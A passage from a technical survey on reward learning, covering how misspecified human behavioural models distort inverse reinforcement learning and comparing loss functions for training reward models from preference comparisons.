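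Giving the robot a more accurate model of teachers does not necessarily improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's actions far better than either alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed a case in which a better predictor of behaviour is worse at inferring rewards. There are two possible rewards and nine observations, three of which are an ambiguous signal that either reward can produce. One model has the correct frequency of this signal under both rewards, while the other has it twice too high under the second reward. The correct model assigns the observed behaviour four times as much probability as the wrong one. But the wrong model treats the ambiguous signal as more likely to come from the second reward, and two of the three signals did. It therefore gives the true rewards a joint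 probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the correct model.

The example also depends on the robot wrongly treating the two rewards as equally likely in advance, when six of the nine observations came from the second. With the right starting odds, the correct model scores 0.148 and the other 0.128. So correcting one error in a system can make its conclusions worse if that error was offsetting another that remains.

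### What each behavioural model tolerates

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a wrong behavioural model from a function class too small to represent the truth. When the behavioural model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined, as White showed for maximum likelihood in general, but it may differ from the person's actual reward. How much the two can differ depends on the model and the kind of error.

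Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Let $f$ be the learner's model, which maps each reward function to a policy, and let $g$ be the process that really produces the person's behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h)=g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. The model $f$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ may be. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that $g$ never produces a policy that $f$ rules out. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one asks that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one that they rank all policies in the same order.

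| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely and every action remains possible | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard whatever pattern people's mistakes follow, as long as the best action is always their most likely choice. A habitual procrastinator would violate this condition. The optimality model fails the stronger standard even when it is correct, because knowing someone's best action doesn't reveal how they rank the others.

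A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If a person acts with $\beta=2$ and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies the same way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling in a finite-sample analysis of imperfect experts. In that analysis, which excludes fully deterministic experts, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's behaviour would justify.

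None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0, or take a detour through a middle state, with a reward of $-10$ on the first step and 10.8 on the second. The person discounts at 0.90, so the detour is worth $-10+0.90\times10.8=-0.28$, and with $\beta=1$ the person takes it 43% of the time. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95. Given the first-step reward, it can match this behaviour only with a second-step reward of 10.23, because $-10+0.95\times10.23=-0.28$. This learned reward is only 5% too low, but a planner that uses it with a discount factor of 0.95 will go straight to the destination, when the true reward would make the detour worth $+0.26$ at that discount factor.

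If the learner doesn't know the cost, the error can be arbitrarily large. Adding $0.95x$ to the reward for the first step and subtracting $x$ from the reward for the second leaves every choice unchanged at a discount factor of 0.95, so the data cannot determine $x$. At 0.90, the same change shifts the value of the detour by $0.05x$.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics differ at all from the true ones, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed in any environment where actions matter. With small errors in the observed policy, no continuous behavioural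 model, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, can guarantee a distance below 1.

This last result matters less when the person has only a weak preference. With $\beta=1$, a person who values one action 0.01 above another picks it 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so opposite rewards produce choice rates only half a percentage point apart. But a wrong choice makes almost no difference to either person, which the distance doesn't reflect because it rescales all rewards to the same size. The result matters more for a person who cares a great deal but chooses very noisily. Requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't remove the problem, since one can always add a large term like the one above that changes the reward's size without changing any choice.

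These results also describe the worst case over reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might come close to the truth for most rewards and still fail their definition because of one contrived pair of reward functions. Prior knowledge can rule out such pairs. For example, if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal, so the impossibility result for the discount factor no longer applies.

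### When the reward error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they first proved a negative result. For any dataset in an environment with continuous actions, the person's true policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still lead to inferred reward parameters whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny regions around the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider too contrived to occur in practice.

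Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, a further rise cannot make it attractive again. They also assume that the data determine a unique reward. Then the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

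$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;E_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that the learner's model predicts for the true reward, and the average on the right is over the states that the person visits. Under these conditions, a better model of people guarantees a smaller bound on the reward error.

For a short-sighted person with discount factor $\gamma^*$, when the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

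$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This goes to zero with the error in the discount factor, but the constant is enormous. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound is 80. A model that chose among the four actions at random would diverge from any policy by at most 1.39.

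The experiments are better evidence than the bound. In three gridworlds where 30% of moves went astray, a simulated person chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly overconfident that moves would succeed. They ran similar tests in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown was the landing pad's position. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They then gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model came closer to the actual behaviour, and no small modelling error produced a disastrous reward.

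Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom determine a unique reward, and that nobody has shown when the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition. Skalse and Abate also criticise comparing rewards by squared distance, because a tiny reward and its negative are close by that measure but rank all policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible, and most of the difference comes from how much the learner already knows. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward had only one unknown number, which leaves no room for the offsetting penalties and rewards in the discounting example. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every transition. A large neural reward model seems closer to their case, although its training favours some functions over others, which a worst-case analysis ignores. *Supervised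 Reward Inference* proposes to avoid the behavioural model by training a network to map behaviour to rewards on tasks where the rewards are known. This method requires labelled tasks that resemble the new one instead of an assumption about people.

### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A learner can have the right formula for how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts. A robot with the right choice set would learn nothing about the shopper's preferences, because the shopper considered only one option.

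Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated the best route that came to mind through a grid containing lava, and a Boltzmann-based learner that assumed a different set of possible routes. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with a learner given the correct set. Negative regret means that the wrong assumption helped.

| Learner's assumed set | Best route available to the person? | Mean regret |
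|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The high mean in the last row came from a few cases with very large regret (the worst was 24.7 over 24 runs). In these cases, the person's choice was the worst route in the learner's assumed set, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

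The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the true and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would give the same demonstration with either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so symmetrical. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava entirely was better. The regret was 0.666.

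They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the last row of the table less likely. That advice fails in the peanut example, where the robot's error is to include an option the shopper never considered. Learning from comparisons largely avoids the problem because the choice set is the pair of responses on the screen. This may be one reason the crude assumptions behind preference-based reward models work as well as they do.

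### Regret against summed reward

The richer model of people does sometimes work better. When annotators compare two short clips of behaviour, or *segments*, most methods assume that they prefer the one with the larger *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this ignores where a segment starts and ends. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its destination. One segment shows two steps towards the destination, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the first.

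Their alternative is that people judge each segment by its regret, here meaning how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under optimal behaviour. The logistic function is then applied to the difference in regret. In the example, the steps towards the destination have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, two for the wasted moves and two for undoing them, so the model predicts a 98% preference for the first segment.

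Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind determine a reward with the right optimal policies, but that preferences by partial return may not. The most practical failure arises in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so it changes no preference. But if each step originally had a reward of −1, it now has a reward of +1, and the best policy is never to reach the destination. Another failure arises when outcomes depend on chance. Annotators who always prefer the higher partial return prefer winning a gamble to declining it, and declining it to losing, whether or not the gamble is worth taking. The partial-return model needs noisy annotators in this case, because random variation in their choices would reveal the sizes of the rewards.

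To test which model better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss in predicting held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained, but the regret model's improvement over guessing is about 70% larger.

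Knox and colleagues also checked the rewards that each model learned. Milli and Dragan's results show that this check is necessary. With roughly 18 to 91 training preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average return was still usually a little higher. The setup favored partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help that model. Without that batch, it did worse than a random policy.

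The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, and the learner has to work out optimal behaviour for every candidate reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated optimal behaviour on a small grid, where this is feasible. Their human data came from a game without chance, so it can't show whether people judge decisions or expected outcomes when chance affects the results.

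Using the wrong model may also do less damage than the theory suggests. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner fits the optimal advantage $Q^*-V^*$ and treats it as a reward. The advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so a policy that maximises its sum still acts optimally. The danger is that the preferences don't determine the constant added to every step's reward, and a small positive constant again rewards the agent for never finishing.

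The dispute has had little effect on most language models so far. The two preference models make the same predictions when both segments start from the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task, as when annotators compare two complete responses to one prompt. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) expect the difference to matter more as developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

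Recent work has looked for less demanding ways to avoid the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences between whole trajectories instead of segments, although this makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. *SP3O* (2026) keeps segments but adds an estimate of what will follow them, without requiring all the assumptions of the regret model.

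Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer, so that their preferences fit the model the learner already uses. Showing annotators the partial return or regret of each segment brought their choices close to the corresponding model's predictions, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Training annotators to apply a model also worked on the training task, but for one of the models it failed on a new task, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question was the simplest method, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

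## Loss functions for reward models trained on comparisons

After annotators compare pairs of responses, developers choose a loss function that determines how each choice changes the reward model's scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry loss. Researchers have proposed both cruder and more elaborate replacements, and several groups have tested them side by side because switching takes only a few lines of code.

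### How strongly each pair moves the scores

Let $d=r_c-r_r$ be the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $p=\sigma(d)$. Most of the losses depend on the scores only through $d$. The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ shows how strongly one pair pulls on the scores during training, much as the influence function shows how far one observation moves an estimate. In the table, a positive pull increases $d$. The table uses $\gamma=2$, $m=1$ and $t=-1$.

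| Loss | Formula | Pull at $d=-4$ | Pull at $d=0$ | Pull at $d=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | $-\log p$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Focal | $-(1-p)^\gamma\log p$ | 1.09 | 0.30 | 0.00002 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-d)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin squared error | $(d-m)^2$ | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Tempered log | $(1-p^{1-t})/(1-t)$ | 0.0003 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Focal loss, often used in image classification, concentrates training on hard examples. Hinge loss penalizes a pair only when the gap between its scores is below $m$, while margin squared error penalizes any departure from a gap of exactly $m$. The tempered log modifies the Bradley-Terry loss so that pairs whose labels strongly contradict the current scores have little effect on training.

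A gap of −4 may mean that the model is badly wrong or that the annotator mislabeled the pair. Suppose a model scores every pair four units apart in the right direction, but one label in ten is wrong. The wrong labels supply 86% of the total gradient magnitude under the Bradley-Terry loss, and practically all of it under focal or hinge loss. This does limited harm as long as the model treats all pairs alike. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.2, where the gradients from the correct and wrong labels cancel, and the ranking stays the same. The damage is worse when a large network learns to fit the individual wrong pairs.

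Squared error has a different problem because it penalises any gap other than 1, even when the ranking is already correct. At a gap of 4, its gradient with respect to the gap is 6, so training pushes the gap back down towards 1.

The losses also estimate different quantities. If many annotators judge the same pair and a fraction $q$ of them prefer A, the reward gap between A and B settles at $\log(q/(1-q))$ under the Bradley-Terry loss, $m(2q-1)$ under squared error, and $m$ under hinge loss for any $q$ above one half. With $m=1$ and $q=0.73$, the gaps are 1, 0.46 and 1. With $q=0.95$, they are 2.9, 0.90 and 1. All three losses rank A first, so best-of-N sampling would choose A over B under any of them. But squared error compresses strong preferences and hinge loss discards their strength, which matters for reinforcement learning because it uses the size of the gap as well as the ranking.

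Pointwise cross-entropy is the crudest of the common options. It labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, then trains an ordinary classifier on single responses:

$$-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log\big(1-\sigma(r_r)\big).$$

This loss depends on the scores themselves as well as the gap between them. When the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores −2, the loss pushes each score with a strength of 0.12. When they score 6 and 2, the gap is the same, but the loss pushes the rejected response's score down with a strength of 0.88 because it is above zero. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes with a strength of 0.02 in both cases.

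### Near ties among pairwise losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight losses on the same data in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, on about 80,000 preference pairs. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. Its four categories count equally toward the average score. The model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

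| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
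| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The first five losses are too close to rank. A score near 94% on 2,985 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test pairs alone. Comparing models on the same pairs removes some of this error, but hardly enough to separate 93.8 from 93.6. The table also has only one score per loss, so it doesn't show how much a score would change in a second training run.

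The temperature variant is a useful check on how much benchmark scores can move for unimportant reasons. It divides the reward gap by a constant $T$ before applying the logistic function. Multiplying all the rewards by $T$ recovers the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so the two losses favour the same rankings and can differ only in how training proceeds. Yet their Chat scores differ by 1.5 points, as much as those of Bradley-Terry and focal loss.

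Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the loss. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the same language model scored 88.1 when trained on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs and 93.8 when trained on the 80,000 selected pairs. This 5.7-point difference is almost four times the spread among the seven pairwise losses.

Liu and colleagues also disclosed that some of their training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, with a check flagging 5,402 prompts in the original dataset. They removed most of these, retrained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and obtained a higher average, 94.3, although removing leaked test questions would normally lower the score. They suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected preferences that conflicted with the benchmark. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, so the removal may not account for the whole gain. The 0.5-point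 gain equals the gap between Bradley-Terry and hinge loss in the original comparison.

Three losses fell clearly behind on particular categories. The tempered log had the best score on Chat but was four points below Bradley-Terry on Chat Hard, which contains deliberately misleading pairs. This fits its slope, since a loss that ignores pairs the model gets badly wrong will ignore difficult correct labels as well as mistaken ones. Margin squared error was 5.6 points below Bradley-Terry on Chat, though slightly ahead of it on Safety and Reasoning. Pointwise cross-entropy had the best score on Safety but was 21 points behind on Chat, which accounts for 5.2 of its 6.2-point deficit in the average.

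The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that the pointwise loss failed in this setting, but weak evidence that Bradley-Terry is the best pairwise loss. Bradley-Terry is both the loss with a guarantee and the plain default here, so the result doesn't fit a simple pattern of crude methods winning. Focal loss and the margin losses are additions to Bradley-Terry that are meant to separate good and bad responses more widely.

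### Order consistency and the case for classifiers

In the 12,000 runs by Sun and colleagues, the pointwise classifier generally beat the Bradley-Terry loss. Their theoretical argument starts from what they call *order consistency*. A learned reward $\hat r$ has this property if, for any two responses with different true rewards,

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0.$$

In other words, $\hat r$ must be an increasing function of the true reward $r$, which is all that best-of-N sampling needs.

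The pointwise loss trains a classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. This loss is motivated by a bound on ordering errors. A pair is ordered correctly if the classifier labels the better response a winner and the worse one a loser, so the probability of a wrong order is at most the sum of the two classification error probabilities. The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a random opponent. If all responses face the same pool of opponents, that probability rises with the true reward, and its log-odds can serve as the score.

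Sun and colleagues also prove that agreement with annotators leads to agreement with the true order. Suppose a model matches the annotators on at least $1-\delta\epsilon$ of comparisons, with $\epsilon$ below 0.15. Then for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the comparisons, sorted by the true gap between the responses, the model finds the true order with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\xi^2+\epsilon\,(1-\xi)^2,$$

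where $\xi$ is the annotators' accuracy at that gap. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\xi=0.95$, the bound is 0.81.

The condition is demanding because it requires the model to agree with more than 85% of new annotations. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with only 70% of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover labels this noisy. It applies to any loss that achieves the required agreement, including Bradley-Terry.

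In one set of experiments, Sun and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons at 40,000 and varied the simulated annotators' error rate from 5% to 38%. The classifiers' performance fell less than Bradley-Terry's as the error rate rose, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The main comparison used noisier labels. If the true scores are roughly normal, the reported range of error rates implies that a little under 30% of those labels were wrong.

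Some of the classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees, which standard software can't easily train with the Bradley-Terry loss. Being able to use them is a practical advantage of the pointwise approach, but comparing them with a Bradley-Terry neural network mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the model. Comparing the two small neural networks is fairer, because they had the same design and settings. Sun and colleagues did not tune those settings separately for each loss, though, so one loss may have been closer to its best performance than the other.

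### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is that prompts differ in how good their responses tend to be. Suppose each response to a prompt is independently acceptable with probability $\sigma(r+b)$, where $b$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt. If exactly one of two responses is acceptable, the probability that it is the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1+b}}{e^{r_1+b}+e^{r_2+b}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

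The offset cancels, and the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. With a pointwise classifier, the offset remains. The classifier must label the worst answer to an easy question 0 and the best answer to a hard question 1, even if the first answer is better.

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model. Suppose quality within a prompt depends equally on two independent features, such as accuracy and clarity. Clarity varies only within prompts, but three quarters of the total variance in accuracy is between prompts. A least-squares classifier trained on single responses then gives accuracy only a quarter of the weight it gives clarity. A pairwise fit uses differences within each prompt, so it weights the two equally. A flexible network can avoid the mistake by learning to recognise which prompts have good responses, but it must learn this from the same limited data.

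This explanation fits the uneven scores in the Skywork-Reward comparison. In the safety data, refusing a harmful request counts as good and refusing a harmless one counts as bad, so each response has a fairly clear label of its own. The pointwise loss did best there. Most of the other training pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses from one language model, so the lowest-scoring response may still be good. The pointwise loss failed on ordinary chat, where quality is mostly relative. But offsets can't explain all the results, since margin squared error is a pairwise loss and also did poorly on Chat.

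Offsets also don't explain why the classifier won in the other study, which used comparisons within a prompt too. Each of its datasets had a narrower purpose, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so the offsets may have been smaller than in a mixture of mathematics, code, safety and chat. Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which gives every response the same pool of opponents. The learned rewards improved under both losses, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Comparing across prompts would remove the classifier's disadvantage, but it also widens the gaps between responses, which makes the simulated labels more accurate. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Human annotators might find such comparisons much harder than the simulated annotators did.

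Label noise is the better-supported explanation, because changing the noise alone reversed the ranking within one study. The Skywork-Reward labels were probably quite clean by this standard. About 73% of the pairs consist of the highest-scored and lowest-scored of five responses, which are easier to tell apart than two random ones. For the adversarial safety data, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This removed many pairs likely to conflict with a Bradley-Terry fit, which may have favoured the loss that the earlier model used.

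It is less clear why noise should hurt Bradley-Terry more. Both losses have a bounded slope, and with scores of −2 and 2, the pointwise loss still has a slope of magnitude 0.88 for each response in a pair whose label contradicts the scores. A natural guess is that the classifier has more bias and less variance, like the biased estimators in portfolio choice. In that case, Bradley-Terry should catch up as data accumulate. It didn't between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons at the default noise level, so either it needs more comparisons or the guess is wrong.

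The studies also differed in what they trained and how they tested it. Liu and colleagues trained a large language model and measured its accuracy on pairs. Sun and colleagues trained small models on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter model and measured the quality of the response these models scored highest out of 500. Accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how well a reward model works for selection or training. Noise is the most likely cause of the disagreement, but other causes can't be ruled out without an experiment that varies one of these factors at a time.

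### Verifiers with correct and incorrect answers

An outcome verifier has a different kind of label, because each solution is correct or incorrect regardless of the others. Any number of the sampled solutions to a problem can be correct, so the pointwise loss can fail in a new way.

Suppose the language model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A verifier that detects only a problem's difficulty can output 0.9 for the easy problems and 0.1 for the hard ones. Its cross-entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for always outputting 0.5, yet it is useless for best-of-N sampling because it gives every solution to a problem the same score. Its pairwise loss on solutions to the same problem is 0.69, no better than guessing.

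Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, use a pairwise loss to train their verifier, a network of about 2 million parameters that reads the internal activations of the language model that wrote the solution instead of rereading the text. For each problem, they pair every correct solution with every incorrect one and minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{incorrect}})$, where $s$ is the verifier's score. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, although no human choices are involved. They also considered pointwise cross-entropy and ListMLE, a loss that fits a complete ranking of the candidates. A complete ranking has to put the correct solutions in some order, but the labels contain no information about that order. The pairwise loss treats the correct solutions as ties. Problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions provide no pairs, so Li and Zhu leave them out.

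This verifier matched or beat a text-based one with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and mathematics dataset. The larger verifier also used a Bradley-Terry ranking loss, so the comparison tests the input rather than the loss.

### Regression on ratings

Annotators can rate each response on several scales instead of choosing the better response. A reward model can then predict the ratings by least squares, without any theory of how people choose. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with the Bradley-Terry loss on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose responses have both ratings and preference labels. The comparison used 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters.

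Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, regression scored 83.2 and Bradley-Terry 68.7. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Some of this large difference comes from the labels, but how much is unknown. The regression models learned from several ratings for each response, while the Bradley-Terry models learned from one preference for each pair. Regression also benefited from the preference labels, because Ahrabian and colleagues combined the ratings into a single score using the weights that best reproduced those labels on a validation set. The regression models also trained for two passes through the data instead of one.

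The Bradley-Terry scores are also low in absolute terms, between 54.5 and 76.1 on a test where guessing gives 50. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model with the same loss from the same Llama model, but on their 80,000 selected pairs, and it scored 92.5. The loss therefore can't explain the Llama model's 68.7 here. More plausibly, the Bradley-Terry loss does badly with a small set of preferences, and detailed ratings make up for the shortage.

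Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger language models and might vanish at around 70 billion parameters, where an earlier study found similar performance. Their own scores support this only weakly. The gap was 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B, one of their strongest models, but 16 for Gemma-2-9B and 28 for Falcon3-10B, the largest model they trained.

### Ranking frames of robot video

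A clearer test of the loss itself comes from robotics, where a reward model judges from camera images how close a robot is to finishing a task described in words. Published results in this field are hard to compare because the methods have used different training data and networks. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, trained the same network with each of six losses on the same 132 demonstrations of simulated tasks, then tested the resulting models on three tasks left out of training.

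The simplest was the triplet loss. It takes an earlier and a later frame from a successful demonstration and requires the later one to match the task description better by some margin. This is the hinge loss, with the later frame as the chosen response. The more theoretical losses came from VIP, a method that treats the score as a value function and links the scores of successive frames through a discount factor.

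In the first test, the models had to pick which of two moments had the higher true reward in recordings of random and clumsy behaviour. With the triplet loss, they were right 68.9% of the time. Two contrastive losses, which also rank later frames above earlier ones but add comparisons with other videos, scored 66.4% and 65.9%. The three losses built on VIP scored between 52.1% and 58.1%. The second test measured how well the models' scores rose during expert demonstrations. The triplet loss led the better contrastive loss by only 62.6 to 61.4, with a spread of about nine points across demonstrations.

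Losses that rank frames did clearly better in these tests than those based on a value function. The evidence that the triplet loss beats the other ranking losses is much weaker. On door opening, one of the three tasks, the triplet loss did slightly worse than a contrastive loss for two of the three camera angles, and none of the losses tracked expert progress well. The most complex loss was unstable and needed a lower learning rate, and it might do better with more than the 132 demonstrations used here. Roy and colleagues measured the rewards directly and did not train robots with them.

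### Margins that depend on the pair

Hinge loss and margin squared error use the same margin for every pair, whether one response is slightly or vastly better than the other. An adaptive margin addresses this by changing the Bradley-Terry loss to $-\log\sigma(d-M)$, where the margin $M$ varies by pair. Setting $M$ usually requires annotators to say how much better the chosen response is.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, calculate the margin from the reward model itself, which can still generate text. Their $M$ is the log-probability the model assigns to the chosen response minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. A positive margin increases the reward gap needed to reach a given loss, while a negative margin reduces it because the label may be wrong. With a gap of −4, a margin of −3 reduces the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the gap from 0.98 to 0.73.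 With a gap of 4, a margin of 3 raises it from 0.02 to 0.27.

The experiment used role-playing dialogue, where people often disagree about quality, with fewer than 5,000 expert comparisons for each of two criteria. The table shows agreement with human labels on 2,000 test pairs, half of them about characters that did not appear in training.

| Loss | Consistency with the character | Attractiveness of the character |
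|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With adaptive margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| With margin and a text-prediction term | 68.6% | 66.4% |

The text-prediction term preserves the model's ability to generate role-play, so its probabilities remain meaningful. The gains are far larger than any difference among the pairwise losses in the Skywork-Reward comparison, and here the more elaborate loss performed better. On consistency for unfamiliar characters, plain Bradley-Terry was right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, so there was plenty of room for the extra information in the model's own probabilities to improve accuracy. As written, the formula sums log-probabilities over all the words in a response, so a long rejected response tends to raise the margin whatever its quality.

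Margins seem to matter less when preference data are plentiful. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models (2023) with a margin term based on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. It dropped the term for Llama 3 (2024) because the benefit had diminished as it collected more data.

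## Richer preference models and sparse data

Most of the losses compared so far give each response a single score. Some preferences don't fit on a single scale, so researchers have built richer models. These models sometimes predict worse than the Bradley-Terry model they were meant to replace. The clearest evidence comes from games, where the models predict which player will win rather than which response people will prefer.

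### What a single score leaves out

A cycle of majorities is the best-known pattern that single scores can't represent, but Bradley-Terry can also fail without one. Suppose the better of any two players wins 60% of the time, however far apart they are in the ranking. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. Over ten such steps, the win rate must rise to 98%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the results, even though the ranking is consistent.

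Single scores also hide differences in taste. If half the annotators strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the pooled data show an even split, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

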